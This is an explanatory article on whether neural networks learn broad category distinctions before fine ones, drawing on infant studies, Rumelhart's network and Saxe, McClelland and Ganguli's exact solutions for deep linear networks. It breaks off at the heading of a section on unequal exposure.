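# Do neural networks learn coarse conceptual distinctions before fine ones?

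## What does it mean to learn a coarse distinction first?

Progressive differentiation is the tendency to learn broad distinctions before the finer ones within them. For example, a learner might first tell animals from plants, then birds from fish, then canaries from robins. Psychologists first described this pattern in children. Artificial neural networks often learn in the same order, and some researchers study them partly to understand how children learn.

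Neural networks usually learn coarse distinctions before fine ones if the broad categories are also the strongest pattern in the training data. Otherwise they may not. *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) shows mathematically that a simplified network trained on data that branches like a family tree learns a pattern sooner the more strongly that pattern ties a group of items to a group of properties. Real data branches less neatly. The answer also depends on what "coarse" and "learned" mean, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from people using those two words differently.

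### Networks, weights and probes

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives to make a new set, and the last layer gives an output, such as the label "dog" or a guess at the next word. The multipliers are called weights. They start out random, so the first outputs are meaningless. Training repeatedly compares the output with the right answer, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This process is called gradient descent. One full pass through the training examples is called an epoch.

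Each item given to a network produces a pattern of activity in the middle layers, called its representation. If a canary and a salmon produce nearly the same pattern, the later layers can hardly treat them differently, but they become able to as the patterns move apart. To track this change, researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and examine each one. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label, such as animal or plant, from the network's internal activity alone. If the probe does well on items it wasn't trained on, the distinction can be decoded from that activity.

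The levels of a hierarchy have different names in different papers. A broad category such as dog is called a superclass, and a narrower one inside it, such as bulldog, is called a class. Linguists prefer the terms hypernym and hyponym.

### Children and the tree of living things

The idea grew out of M. R. Quillian's 1968 proposal that people store concepts in a tree, in which a canary is a bird, a bird is an animal and an animal is a living thing. The tree stores each fact once, with the most general concept it applies to, so "has skin" is stored with animal, and a person who wonders whether canaries have skin climbs the tree to find out. The proposal predicts that people should confirm "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary has skin". *Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2003) recounts that early experiments supported this prediction, but the difference could disappear once experimenters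 controlled for how typical and how frequent the properties were. People also confirm that a chicken is an animal faster than they confirm that it is a bird, which is hard to explain if they climb the tree, because they would reach bird first.

The tree was a better description of how people gain and lose knowledge. In 1975 Elizabeth Warrington studied patients with what is now called semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what things are. The patients had lost specific facts about a canary but still knew general ones. Warrington suggested that children learn in the reverse order, starting with the general facts at the top of the tree and working down to the specific ones.

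Frank Keil's 1979 work fits that suggestion. Keil asked children from kindergarten to sixth grade whether it was silly to say, for example, that a pig could be sorry or that a rock could be an hour long. If a child accepted the same predicates for two things, Keil put them on the same branch of that child's tree. One kindergartner's tree had only a few branches, with a flower, a chair, milk and school recess all on one of them. Older children's trees had more branches. But this tests which sentences a child will accept, and because it depends on language, it doesn't show what happens in the first years of life.

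Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough studied infants instead. In their 1993 experiment, an infant handled a series of toy birds for 15 seconds each, then got a tray with a new bird and a toy plane. Nine-month-olds preferred the plane, although the experimenters had tried to pick a new bird that looked less like the earlier birds than the plane did. When the distinction was narrower, such as dogs versus horses, infants showed no comparable preference until 12 months. In *Advancing downward to the basic level* (2000), Mandler and McDonough acted out small scenes with toys, such as washing dishes in a sink, and let children copy them. Fourteen-month-olds washed the dishes in a bathtub as readily as in a sink.

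Critics doubted that the toys had been matched well enough, since the planes may have looked less like the birds than the birds looked like each other. Sabina Pauen partly addressed this concern by using animals and furniture that independent raters judged more alike across the two categories than within each one. Infants of 10 and 11 months still told the categories apart, but only the 11-month-olds reliably distinguished individual kinds of object.

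Studies that measure looking instead of handling give less consistent results. *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood* (Alessandroni and Rodríguez, 2020) reviews one that supports the broad-first claim. Two-month-olds who had seen pictures of several mammals treated new mammals as familiar and furniture as new, while others who had seen only cats formed no category that excluded dogs, rabbits or elephants. But several experiments in the same review found categories as narrow as a single kind of animal or furniture from three months of age, much earlier than the toy studies would suggest. *The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2000) summarises Mandler's explanation, which is that infants have two sorts of category. Those based on what a thing is start broad, and those based on visual similarity mostly start at the middle level of dog and cat. The distinction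 is reasonable, but it makes the broad-first claim harder to refute, because any narrow category that appears early can be classed as merely visual.

*Lumping and splitting* (Vales, Stevens and Fisher, 2020) tested this more directly by using one task at both ages. In the first experiment, 25 children aged four to five and 25 aged seven to eight laid out picture cards on a board, placing things that go together close together. The cards showed animals, foods, clothes and tools, and half the items in each domain also shared a theme, either summer or the farm. Both age groups kept the domains apart, but only the older children placed shorts closer to sunglasses than to a scarf. However, the difference between the ages was not statistically significant, and a summer theme is not a narrower category in the way that birds are a narrower category than animals. The second experiment partly addressed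 these problems by giving new children one domain at a time, with birds against mammals as one of the contrasts. Both age groups tended to put related items closer together, and the older children did so more strongly. So four-year-olds probably already have the finer distinctions in a weak form, and these strengthen with age.

### Rumelhart's network

Around 1990, David Rumelhart trained a small network on the facts in Quillian's tree without building the tree into the network. It has one input unit for each of eight things (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) and one for each of four relations ("is a", "is", "can" and "has"). When the "canary" and "can" units are on, the correct output is "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The eight item units feed into a layer of eight representation units, where the order of learning shows. The input doesn't mark a robin as more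 like a canary than like an oak, so any similarity between their representations has to come from training.

Rogers and McClelland retrained this network and recorded its eight representations at several points during training. After 50 epochs, they were all nearly the same. After 100, the four animals had moved closer together and away from the four plants, but the finer grouping was still wrong, with the oak closer to the rose than to the pine. After 150, the trees had separated from the flowers and the birds from the fish, and the individual items within each group were becoming distinct. The splits happened in steps, with one level largely complete before the next began.

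The broad split comes first, even though every fact appears equally often in training, because early on all the animals have much the same representation, so a weight change made for one affects them all. A change that strengthens the output "move" for the canary also strengthens it for the robin, the salmon and the sunfish. That is right for all four, so the changes made for each of them add up. A change that strengthens "fly" is right for the two birds but wrong for the two fish, so the next few examples undo it. The network can't make much progress on flying and swimming until its representations of birds and fish differ somewhat. But the weights that shape those representations change only to the extent that this would reduce the output error, and at first the later layers can make little use of a difference between birds and fish. Progress on the finer split is therefore slow until both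 the representations and the later layers have begun to change.

Rogers and McClelland stress that coherent covariation, the tendency of certain properties to occur together across many items, is crucial. The tree emerges from what things have and do, even without category names such as "bird". The number of examples does not explain the order. Three of the eight items are yellow and only two have wings, yet the network learns that a canary has wings well before it learns that a canary is yellow. This is because wings occur together with feathers and flying, while yellowness occurs with no particular set of other properties.

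The simulation shows that gradient descent on the right kind of data is enough to produce the order of learning seen in children, but not that children learn this way. Its data is also very clean. The network was given eight items, encoded as distinctly from one another as possible, and a list of their true properties. A network that starts from pixels has to find the properties too.

### Adults learning about planets

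If the order comes from the structure of the data and from learning in small steps, adults should also show it when they learn an unfamiliar hierarchy. Rubruck, Saxe and Summerfield (2023), in *Learning Dynamics of Semantic Knowledge in Humans and Neural Networks*, tested this with 49 adults and a set of invented planets. On each trial a participant saw a planet, chose three properties from a set and then saw the correct answer. Every planet had one property from each of three levels of a hidden hierarchy. Over eight blocks of trials, people learned the top level fastest and were nearly perfect on it by the later blocks. They also did better on the middle level than on the bottom one.

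The comparison between the middle and bottom levels is the most informative. The networks' version of the task had four items and seven properties: one shared by all four items, two that each belonged to a pair, and four that each belonged to a single item. If the human task had the same layout, the top property was true of every planet, so a participant could get it right without telling any planet from another. The middle level does require a distinction, and participants still learned the properties at that level before those at the bottom.

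Level and block both had clear effects on accuracy, but their interaction was not significant (p = 0.067). The interaction matters because a constant advantage for broad properties could just mean they are easier, whereas under progressive differentiation the gap should open and then close as the finer levels catch up. The comparison with networks is better evidence for this pattern. Rubruck and colleagues trained small networks from starting weights of different sizes and compared, block by block, which properties people and networks linked to which items. The networks with small starting weights, which are known to learn level by level, came closest to the human pattern.

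### What counts as coarse

In all of these studies, "coarse" refers to the breadth of a category. "Animal" is coarser than "bird" because every bird is an animal. Researchers also use "coarse", or similar words, for size. A face is larger than an eye, and the topic of a paragraph is a larger pattern than a pair of neighbouring words. A network that learns broad categories before narrow ones need not learn large patterns before small ones. A language model could separate words for living things from words for tools before it separates birds from fish, and at the same stage of training predict which word tends to follow another before it can identify the paragraph's topic.

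Frequency also complicates the question. A superclass has at least as many examples as any class inside it, so a network usually gets more practice on the broad distinction. If it learns that distinction first, the extra practice may be the only reason. The yellow canary example shows that breadth and frequency can be separated in a small network. They can also be separate in everyday speech, where "dog" is more common than "animal" and children say it earlier, an instance of what psychologists call the basic-level effect. To test the effect of breadth alone, an experimenter has to balance the examples or at least count them.

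### What counts as learned

The most obvious test is whether the network outputs "animal" when it should. A more lenient test is whether the distinction can be read from the network's representations, either with a probe or by measuring distances between patterns. The two tests give different times for Rumelhart's network. Its representations formed the correct tree by epoch 150, but Rogers and McClelland trained it for 3,500 epochs before every output was within 0.1 of its target, on a scale from 0 to 1.

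Infants show the same gap on a larger scale. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, scanned the brains of awake babies while they looked at pictures from 12 categories. In the 101 two-month-olds with usable scans, activity in the part of visual cortex that handles objects already separated animate from inanimate things, after adjusting for size, colour and shape. Infants' looking behaviour does not show this distinction until about 10 months. The scans also don't fit a simple broad-first account, because neither level clearly came first in them. The narrower categories were present to a similar degree at two months, and the broad split was the one that strengthened greatly with age. Its correlation with the brain data rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

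A network can also represent a distinction without using it. For example, a probe may cleanly separate animals from plants in one layer even though the weights after that layer ignore the difference. To test whether the network uses the distinction, researchers change the layer's activity along the direction the probe uses to separate the two classes and check whether the output changes. This is the most demanding of the tests, and it matters most for predicting how a system will behave. It can also reverse the order that the other tests suggest. Suppose a probe can distinguish animals from plants at an early checkpoint and birds from fish only at a later one, but the training task rewards only species names. The network may then use the finer distinction as soon as it appears and never use the broad one on its own.

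## Why does a deep linear network learn broad categories first?

Rogers and McClelland's account of Rumelhart's network explains why the broad split comes first, but it can't be used to calculate how much sooner that split appears than the finer ones, or how the gap depends on the data. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli simplified the network until they could solve its learning equations exactly. They applied the solution to categories in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018; journal version 2019). Their network learns each pattern in the data at a rate set by that pattern's strength, and in a hierarchy the broad patterns are the strongest.

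### A network simple enough to solve

The network has an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer, with one set of weights between each layer and the next. The input x is a list with a 1 for the item present and a 0 for every other item. The first set of weights, W₁, turns the input into hidden activity h = W₁x, which is the item's representation. The second set, W₂, turns that activity into a list of predicted properties, ŷ = W₂h. The network is linear because each hidden unit passes on the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged. In most networks, each hidden unit first bends that sum through a curve or cuts it off at a threshold.

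This is a severe restriction, since two linear steps in a row can do nothing that one could not: W₂ and W₁ multiply out to a single set of weights. But it also makes the network a good control. Saxe points out in *Précis of Deep linear neural networks* that networks with one weight layer and with several can represent the same linear functions, so any difference in how they learn must come from depth.

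A small example, adapted from theirs, shows the whole theory. The four items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The two animals move and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The network has to learn only these facts, which form a table of ones and zeros, M, with seven rows for the properties and four columns for the items.

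After each item, gradient descent shrinks the squared error between the true properties y and the prediction ŷ:

ΔW₂ = λ (y − ŷ) hᵀ

ΔW₁ = λ W₂ᵀ (y − ŷ) xᵀ

Here λ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Under the first rule, the weight from a hidden unit to a property changes in proportion to the error on that property times the unit's activity. The second rule passes the error back through W₂ to calculate how each hidden unit's activity should have differed. So each layer's changes depend on the other layer. If the hidden activity h is close to zero, W₂ hardly changes, and if W₂ is close to zero, W₁ hardly changes.

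When λ is small, the weights barely move during one pass through the four items. That allows Saxe and colleagues to add up the changes from all the items and treat training as a smooth process. If time is measured in units of 1/λ epochs, the learning rate drops out and the equations become

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ (M − W₂W₁)

dW₂/dt = (M − W₂W₁) W₁ᵀ

With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 epochs. The expression in brackets is the part of the table that the network still has wrong, and learning stops when it reaches zero. The training data now appear only through M, so all that matters is which properties go with which items. (This form also assumes that the inputs for different items have nothing in common, one of several assumptions that the next section relaxes.)

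### Splitting the data into modes

These equations still tie every weight to every other. To untangle them, Saxe and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing any table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a mode. Its vector v gives every item a score, its vector u gives every property a score, and its singular value s gives the strength of the link between the two. All the vectors have length 1, so s alone measures the size of the pattern. The modes are also independent, meaning that no mode contains any part of another.

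The example has four modes. In the first, every item has the same score. In the second, the animals have positive scores and the plants negative ones. In the third, the canary and the salmon have scores of opposite sign, and the plants have zero. In the fourth, the oak and the rose have scores of opposite sign, and the animals have zero.

We can calculate their strengths by counting shared properties. The canary has three properties. It shares two of them with the salmon (growing and moving) and one with each plant (growing). The square of a mode's singular value is the sum of these counts, with a plus sign for items on the canary's side of the split and a minus sign for items on the other side. For the mode common to all items, the sum is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, so its singular value is √7, about 2.65. For animal against plant, the sum is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, so its singular value is √3, about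 1.73. For canary against salmon, it is 3 − 2 = 1. The same count starting from the oak gives 1 for oak against rose.

Each mode also changes the network's predictions in a specific way. Once the network has fully learned the first mode, it gives every item the same predictions, which are the averages over the four items: 1 for growing, a half for moving and for having roots, and a quarter for each of the four individual properties. The animal–plant mode then raises the prediction for moving to 1 for the animals and lowers it to 0 for the plants, and does the reverse for roots. It also raises the predictions for flying and swimming to a half for both animals and lowers them to 0 for both plants. The network can't predict which animal flies or which plant has petals until it learns the last two modes.

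### Why stronger modes grow sooner

Suppose W₁ carries a mode from the items into the hidden layer with strength c, and W₂ carries it from there to the properties with strength d. The strength of the mode in the network as a whole is then a = cd. Rewritten in terms of modes, the learning equations become

dc/dt = d (s − cd)

dd/dt = c (s − cd)

No other mode appears in them, so each mode grows as if the others did not exist. This separation is exact only for starting weights that are already lined up with the modes, but it is a good approximation for small random ones. The equations also keep c² − d² constant throughout training. If both strengths start near zero they therefore stay nearly equal, and the pair of equations reduces to one:

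da/dt = 2a (s − a)

The factor s − a is the part of the mode that the network has yet to learn. It is largest at the start, so on its own it would make learning fastest then. The factor a slows early learning because how fast each layer learns a mode depends on how strongly the other layer already carries it. At the start both layers carry the mode weakly, so both learn it slowly.

While a is small, s − a is close to s, and the mode grows exponentially at rate 2s, like money at compound interest. A modest difference in the rate then produces a large difference in the result. Suppose the modes in the example all start at a strength of 0.01. After half a unit of time, the mode common to all items has reached 0.13, the animal–plant mode 0.055 and the two finest modes 0.027. The growth slows only as a mode nears its full strength. The exact solution, starting from strength a₀, is an S-shaped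 curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

The 2013 paper on hierarchies by Saxe and colleagues gives the time at which this curve reaches half its final height:

t_half = (1/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

The logarithm changes slowly with s, so the half-rise time is roughly proportional to 1/s. From the weakest mode in the example to the strongest, the logarithm grows by about a fifth, from 4.6 to 5.6, while 1/s falls by more than 60%. The half-rise times are about 1.05, 1.49 and 2.30, ordered from the broadest distinction to the narrowest.

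The hidden layer, like the output, shows progressive differentiation, and we can derive this from the equations without running a simulation. An item's position in the hidden layer has one coordinate per mode, which is the item's score on that mode times the square root of the mode's current strength. At the start, all four strengths are equal, and the canary is equally far from the salmon and the oak. At around 1.5 time units, it is 1.8 times as far from the oak as from the salmon. By the end of training, the ratio falls to 1.2 because the canary and the salmon have also moved apart.

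### What depth contributes

In a network with a single weight layer, no other layer has to carry the signal first. The equation for a mode's strength b loses its extra factor:

db/dt = s − b

A mode that starts from zero has strength b(t) = s (1 − e^(−t)), where s is its final strength. Strong modes still grow faster in absolute terms, but they have proportionally more to gain, so at any given time every mode has reached the same fraction of its final strength. All of them reach half at t = ln 2, or about 0.69.

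| Mode | Singular value | Half-rise time, two weight layers | Half-rise time, one weight layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all four items | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| Animal against plant | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 1.49 | 0.69 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 2.30 | 0.69 |

Both networks are trained on the same data, follow the same gradient and end up with the same answers, so the staging must come from the second weight layer. The table also shows that depth does not help the network learn the broad split, since the shallow network gets halfway there in less than half the time. Depth slows all learning in this example, but it slows the weak patterns most, so the coarse distinctions come first because the fine ones are delayed more.

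One extra layer is enough to produce the effect, and further layers change it surprisingly little. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, in the *Supplementary Information* to the 2019 paper, solve the case of a linear network with any number L of weight layers. The growth equation becomes

da/dt = L (s − a) a^(2 − 2/L)

The power of a is zero with one layer, which gives the shallow equation, and 1 with two layers, as above. It rises towards 2 as more layers are added, without reaching it. Once they had adjusted the learning rate to suit each depth, Saxe and colleagues found that extra layers slowed training modestly and left the S-shaped curve intact. They also found that every hidden layer in these networks represented every distinction in the hierarchy, so the layers did not specialise in broad or narrow categories.

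The formulas remain reasonably accurate outside the conditions that make them exact. In their 2013 work on exact solutions, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 items with 1,000 properties generated from a five-level tree. They used small random starting weights, which don't keep the modes perfectly separate. The predicted curves were close to those of the linear networks and to those of a network whose hidden units had a standard S-shaped nonlinearity. Saxe and colleagues warned that the second match probably depends on the task. This task favoured a match because a linear network can also solve it.

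### Why broad splits are the stronger ones

The theory so far implies only that a deep linear network learns strong modes first. Whether those modes correspond to broad categories depends on the data. To show that the four-item example is typical, Saxe and colleagues needed a general description of hierarchical data, which they based on evolution.

Properties can be generated from a family tree with the items at the tips of its branches. A coin toss decides whether the common ancestor at the root has a given property. The value then passes down the tree, with a small chance of flipping along each branch. Items that separated recently usually agree on the property, and items that separated long ago agree less often. Repeating this independently many times gives a large set of properties that no one has sorted into "animal properties" and "bird properties" in advance.

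For data of this kind, the modes match the branching points of the tree exactly. Each one separates the groups that part at a single branching point and gives a score of zero to everything outside them. The strength of a mode at level l follows from how many properties the items share. For a regular tree with P items, it is

s² = P × (Δ_l/n_l + Δ_(l+1)/n_(l+1) + …)

Here n is the number of branches at a level, and Δ is the number of extra properties that two items share by being in the same branch at that level. The sum runs from level l down to the individual items. In the four-item example, all items share one property, two animals or two plants share one more, and each item has one property of its own, so each Δ is 1. The numbers of branches are 1, 2 and 4. The formula gives 4 × (1 + ½ + ¼) = 7 for the top level, 4 × (½ + ¼) = 3 for the next and 4 × ¼ = 1 for the last, the same values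 as before.

If closer relatives share more properties, every term in the sum is positive. Each step down the tree removes one term, so a finer split has a smaller singular value than the split above it. Together with the growth equation, this amounts to a proof that a deep linear network trained on data from such a tree learns the broad splits first. The proof holds in the limit of very many properties, but when Saxe and colleagues generated data with only 200 properties and six levels, the singular values still fell from each level to the next.

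However, the proof guarantees only the order of learning, not the size of the gaps between learning times. Suppose that each item in the example had a hundred properties of its own instead of one. The squared singular values would then be 106, 102 and 100, and the half-rise times would be 0.337, 0.342 and 0.345. The network would still learn the broad split first, but the differences would be too small to notice in its checkpoints. The order is visible only if a large fraction of the properties belong to the upper levels, where many items share them.

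### Jumps between plateaus

Psychologists have long reported that children's understanding can stand still for some time and then change quickly. The S-shaped curve follows the same pattern. A mode's rapid rise takes about 2/s units of time, however small its starting strength a₀. But the wait before the rise grows without limit as a₀ shrinks, by about 1.15/s for each tenfold reduction.

In the worked example the stages overlap because a starting strength of 0.01 is fairly large. The slowest modes take about 2 units of time to rise and reach their midpoint at 2.30, so they are already growing while the animal–plant split is forming. If the starting strength is one millionth, the midpoints move to 2.79, 4.15 and 6.91, but the rises still last only 0.76, 1.15 and 2 units. Each rise then ends before the next begins, and the network spends most of its training on plateaus, where little seems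 to change. This explains why, in the experiment with invented planets, only the networks with small starting weights learned clearly level by level. A single-layer network has no such plateaus, and its progress is fastest at the beginning and slows steadily.

A network may start learning a distinction well before the distinction becomes visible. In the growth equation, a mode doesn't switch on at a particular moment. It grows exponentially even during a plateau, but is still too small to visibly affect the output.

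### False beliefs along the way

Children sometimes hold beliefs that nobody taught them and no experience could have supported, such as that worms have bones, an example from Susan Carey's 1985 work on conceptual change. Such beliefs are hard to explain if a child simply accumulates associations between things and their properties, because the child's knowledge should then only get more accurate. Saxe and colleagues show that a deep linear network makes the same kind of mistake because it learns different modes at different times.

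During training, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly temporarily rises, although the training data gives the correct value of 0 from the start. The prediction begins close to 0. The mode common to all items pushes it up towards a quarter, since one item in four can fly. The animal–plant mode pushes it up by another quarter, since half the animals can fly. The canary–salmon mode lowers it by a half, but the network learns that mode last, so for a while it applies to the salmon something typical of animals in general. With a starting strength of 0.01, the prediction climbs to about 0.30 at 1.8 units of time, then falls below 0.02 by 4 units. With a starting strength a hundred times smaller, the stages are further apart and the prediction peaks at about 0.43.

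Gradient descent can make one answer worse while reducing the total error. Suppose the network cannot yet distinguish the salmon from the canary and gives both the same value for flying. Moving that value from a quarter to a half raises the squared error on the salmon from 0.06 to 0.25, but lowers the error on the canary from 0.56 to 0.25. The total falls from about 0.62 to 0.50, which is the lowest it can go until the network separates the two animals.

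A single-layer network never goes through this phase. It learns all its modes at the same rate, so the two contributions that raise its prediction that salmon fly always balance the one that lowers it. The prediction starts at zero and stays there throughout training.

The same mechanism affects how the network generalizes new facts. Suppose we teach it that a canary has some unfamiliar property by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. The network will then attribute the property to other items in proportion to how similar their representations are to the canary's. In the example, at 1.05 units of time, the salmon gets the new property at a strength of 0.83 and the oak at 0.56. By the end of training, these fall to 0.37 and 0.14. Saxe and colleagues compare this with experiments in which young children extend a new fact about one living thing to distant relatives,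 and older children only to closer ones.

This is only suggestive as an account of children. The network's "belief" that salmon fly is a number that peaks at 0.30, where 1 means yes, so whether it counts as a belief depends on the threshold one chooses. A child may also reach a false belief by a different process, such as reasoning explicitly that worms have bones because worms are animals and animals have bones. However, temporary false beliefs are not enough to show that a learner is doing more than adjusting associations to reduce its errors, because a network with two linear layers does only that and still produces them.

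### Base rates come before any distinction

A network that has learned only the first mode in the example gives the average of all the correct answers, whatever the input. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied this phase in detail in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. The optimal constant solution is the best answer a learner can give if it ignores its input. When training minimises the squared error, this solution is the list of base rates, meaning how often each property or label is correct overall.

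In the four-item example, the network learns the base rates first because all four items grow. Without that property, the canary has two properties, sharing one with the salmon and none with the plants. The squared singular value is then 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3 for the constant mode and 2 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 3 for animal against plant, so the two modes rise together and there is no separate base-rate phase. This example alone therefore doesn't show that the phase occurs more generally.

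Rubruck and colleagues found two reasons why it is common. One is that almost all practical networks have bias terms, which are adjustable numbers that a unit adds to its total whatever the input. A bias term works like an extra input that is always on, so it gives all the items something in common. In the example without growing, a bias on the hidden layer raises the singular value of the constant mode from √3 to √15, or about 3.87, and doesn't change the other modes. From the same starting strength as before, the base rates now reach the halfway point at 0.56 units of time, before the animal–plant split at 1.49. This happens even if the bias starts at zero, because the speedup comes from the network's ability to change the bias. Biases on the output layer act even sooner, because their effect doesn't pass through small weights.

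The other reason is that real inputs resemble one another. Photographs of different digits share a dark background and a bright centre, which together act like a bias term. Rubruck and colleagues tested this idea by training convolutional networks to give hierarchical labels to eight kinds of handwritten digit. Even after they removed the bias terms, the outputs first moved towards the base rates and only later began to depend on the image. When they then placed each kind of digit in its own region of a larger image, so that no two kinds overlapped, the early move towards the base rates disappeared. This is good evidence that the overlap between inputs caused the early move, because the labels stayed the same and only the overlap changed.

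They also proved that under certain symmetry conditions the constant mode always has the largest singular value. By the counting rule, if every pair of items has something in common, the constant mode adds up all the overlaps, while any mode that separates items subtracts some. Natural images meet the conditions only approximately, but when the team measured the similarity between images in several standard datasets, the dominant pattern in each was close to constant.

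People showed a similar early bias. Over three days, participants learned which pictures of plants belonged with which planets, and the labels again formed a three-level hierarchy. If people begin with base rates, they should choose the broad labels too often at first, because each broad label applies to more planets than a narrow one does. At the top level of the hierarchy, the rate at which participants correctly left out labels that did not apply fell early in training and then recovered. A second group of participants showed the same pattern. The drop is informative because linear networks without bias terms learn the same hierarchy without it.

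The human result is weaker evidence about mechanism. People would produce the same drop if they noticed that a few buttons were often right and deliberately pressed those when unsure. Rubruck and colleagues say they cannot tell whether something like a bias term or the similarity of the stimuli was responsible. The bias was also short-lived in people, which resembles the single-layer networks more than the deep ones. This comparison is only qualitative, because people and networks learn on such different timescales.

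The base-rate phase can be mistaken for coarse-first learning. If nine of every ten training images show animals, a network that answers "animal" to everything is right 90% of the time before it can tell an animal from a plant. Its accuracy on narrow labels will be poor at that point, since no single narrow label is right very often. The gap between the two scores would come entirely from the base rates. To rule this out, a researcher can give every label the same number of test examples, or check that the output changes with the input.

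A later experiment extends the comparison with people to a task that has no category tree. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 people to sort eight cartoon bees, which differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, into good and bad ones. A rule based on one of these features did better than chance, but some bees were exceptions to it. People learned the bees that fitted the simple rule sooner than the exceptions, and so did small nonlinear networks trained on the same problem. In one version of the task, any of the three features could serve as the starting rule. Among 20 people who had mastered this version, those who had relied on a feature during learning tended to rely on it again when another feature was hidden. Unlike the linear networks, the nonlinear ones had to learn something that no single weighted sum of features can express,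 but they still began with the part that covered the most cases.

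## When does the coarse-first order fail?

Saxe and colleagues proved the coarse-first order for a network that starts with small weights and learns by gradient descent from tree-shaped data. The proof also assumes that every item appears equally often and that the inputs for different items have nothing in common. If the weights don't start small, the network can learn the broad and fine splits at the same time. Dropping one of the other conditions can, in most cases, let a fine split come first. A small change can be enough, as the example of four living things (canary, salmon, oak and rose) shows. In the standard version, every mode starts at a strength of 0.01, and the animal–plant split reaches half strength at 1.49 units of time and the canary–salmon split at 2.30.

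### Large starting weights

A two-layer network learns in stages because each layer has to wait for the other. If one layer starts out large, the other can learn straight away. The two equations for c and d, the strengths with which the layers carry a mode, combine into

da/dt = √(k² + 4a²) × (s − a)

Here a = cd is the strength of the mode in the whole network, s is its final strength, and k = c² − d² is the imbalance between the layers, which stays constant during training. When k is zero, the equation reduces to the one that produces the stages. When k is large, the square root barely changes as the mode grows, so all modes approach their final strengths at the same rate, as in a single-layer network. For modes that start from zero with k = 1, the half-rise times are 0.42 for the mode common to all four items and 0.60 for the finest ones. With k = 10, they are 0.068 and 0.069, which are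 too close for any set of checkpoints to separate.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the learning equations exactly across this whole range. The two extremes are known as the rich and lazy regimes. In the rich regime, training reshapes the network's representations to fit the task. In the lazy regime, the weights move little relative to their starting size, and the network fits the data mostly by recombining features it had from the start. Lazy learning can result from an imbalance between layers, large random initial weights in every layer, or an extremely wide network.

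In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022) compared three kinds of starting weights in networks learning a hierarchy of eight living things. With small random weights, the error fell slowly and in steps. With large random weights, it fell quickly and smoothly. It fell just as quickly with large weights that were balanced across the two layers. All three networks ended up giving the same answers, but the hidden layer reflected the hierarchy only in the networks that started with small or balanced weights.

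The third network shows that a hierarchy in the finished representations is no evidence that the network learned it in stages. The four-item example gives the same result. After training from small balanced weights, the canary's representation is 1.17 times as far from the oak's as from the salmon's. If the second layer starts out much larger (k = −10), the ratio is 1.40, although the network learned all its modes almost simultaneously. If the first layer starts out larger (k = 10), the ratio is 1.005, so the hierarchy is almost absent. Dominé and colleagues found a matching difference in generalisation. A network with a large second layer extended a new property along the branches of the hierarchy, while one with a large first layer did not.

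It is hard to predict from this where a practical network will fall between lazy and rich learning. Dominé and colleagues show that a common way of setting the starting weights approaches their solvable case as networks get wider. But they found that some networks whose layers narrow or widen start out lazy and turn rich later, because their starting features cannot fit the data. They also do not expect the linear result to carry over to nonlinear networks, where large weights in the later layer can quickly lead to rich learning. Researchers have to examine a particular network's checkpoints to find out whether it learns in stages.

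### A network that already knows something

Small starting weights also represent a network that has not learned anything yet. A network that has already had some training may start with some modes stronger than others, and the order of learning is quite sensitive to this. If the canary–salmon mode starts at 0.05 instead of 0.01, it is still only 5% learned, but it then reaches half strength at time 1.47, just before the animal–plant mode, which reverses the order.

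Prior knowledge can also slow learning. Braun and colleagues trained a network on their hierarchy and then swapped the properties of two neighbouring items, such as the two fish. In the exact solution, the network never learns the swap. It converges to a point where the old distinction has vanished and the new one cannot start growing. In simulations, small numerical errors eventually push the network off this point, but only after a long delay. The delay occurs because the new facts exactly reverse the old ones. It does not depend on how broad the distinction is, since a swap higher up the tree causes the same delay. Single-layer networks learn the swap without difficulty.

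### Inputs that resemble each other

In the four-item example, each item has its own input unit, so the inputs share no features, whereas photographs and sentences resemble one another in some ways but not others. Saxe and colleagues' general equations include a term for these resemblances, but their solution omits it. Braun, Dominé and their colleagues also omit it and name this as one of the main limits of their results.

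The special case where the inputs differ along the same splits as the properties, but by different amounts, is easy to solve. If r is the size of the input difference along a given split, relative to the standard example, the mode for that split initially grows at rate 2rs instead of 2s. A visually striking split is therefore faster to learn than you would expect from its properties alone. If the canary and the salmon look twice as different as before, perhaps because one always appears against sky and the other in water, their split reaches half strength at time 0.97, before the animal–plant split, which still takes until 1.49.

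Conversely, if animals look consistently different from plants, the broad split comes even earlier than the theory predicts. A researcher may then attribute the order entirely to the hierarchy of properties when it is partly due to the pictures. In Rubruck and colleagues' experiment with overlapping digits, the inputs alone changed the course of learning.

### Unequal exposure

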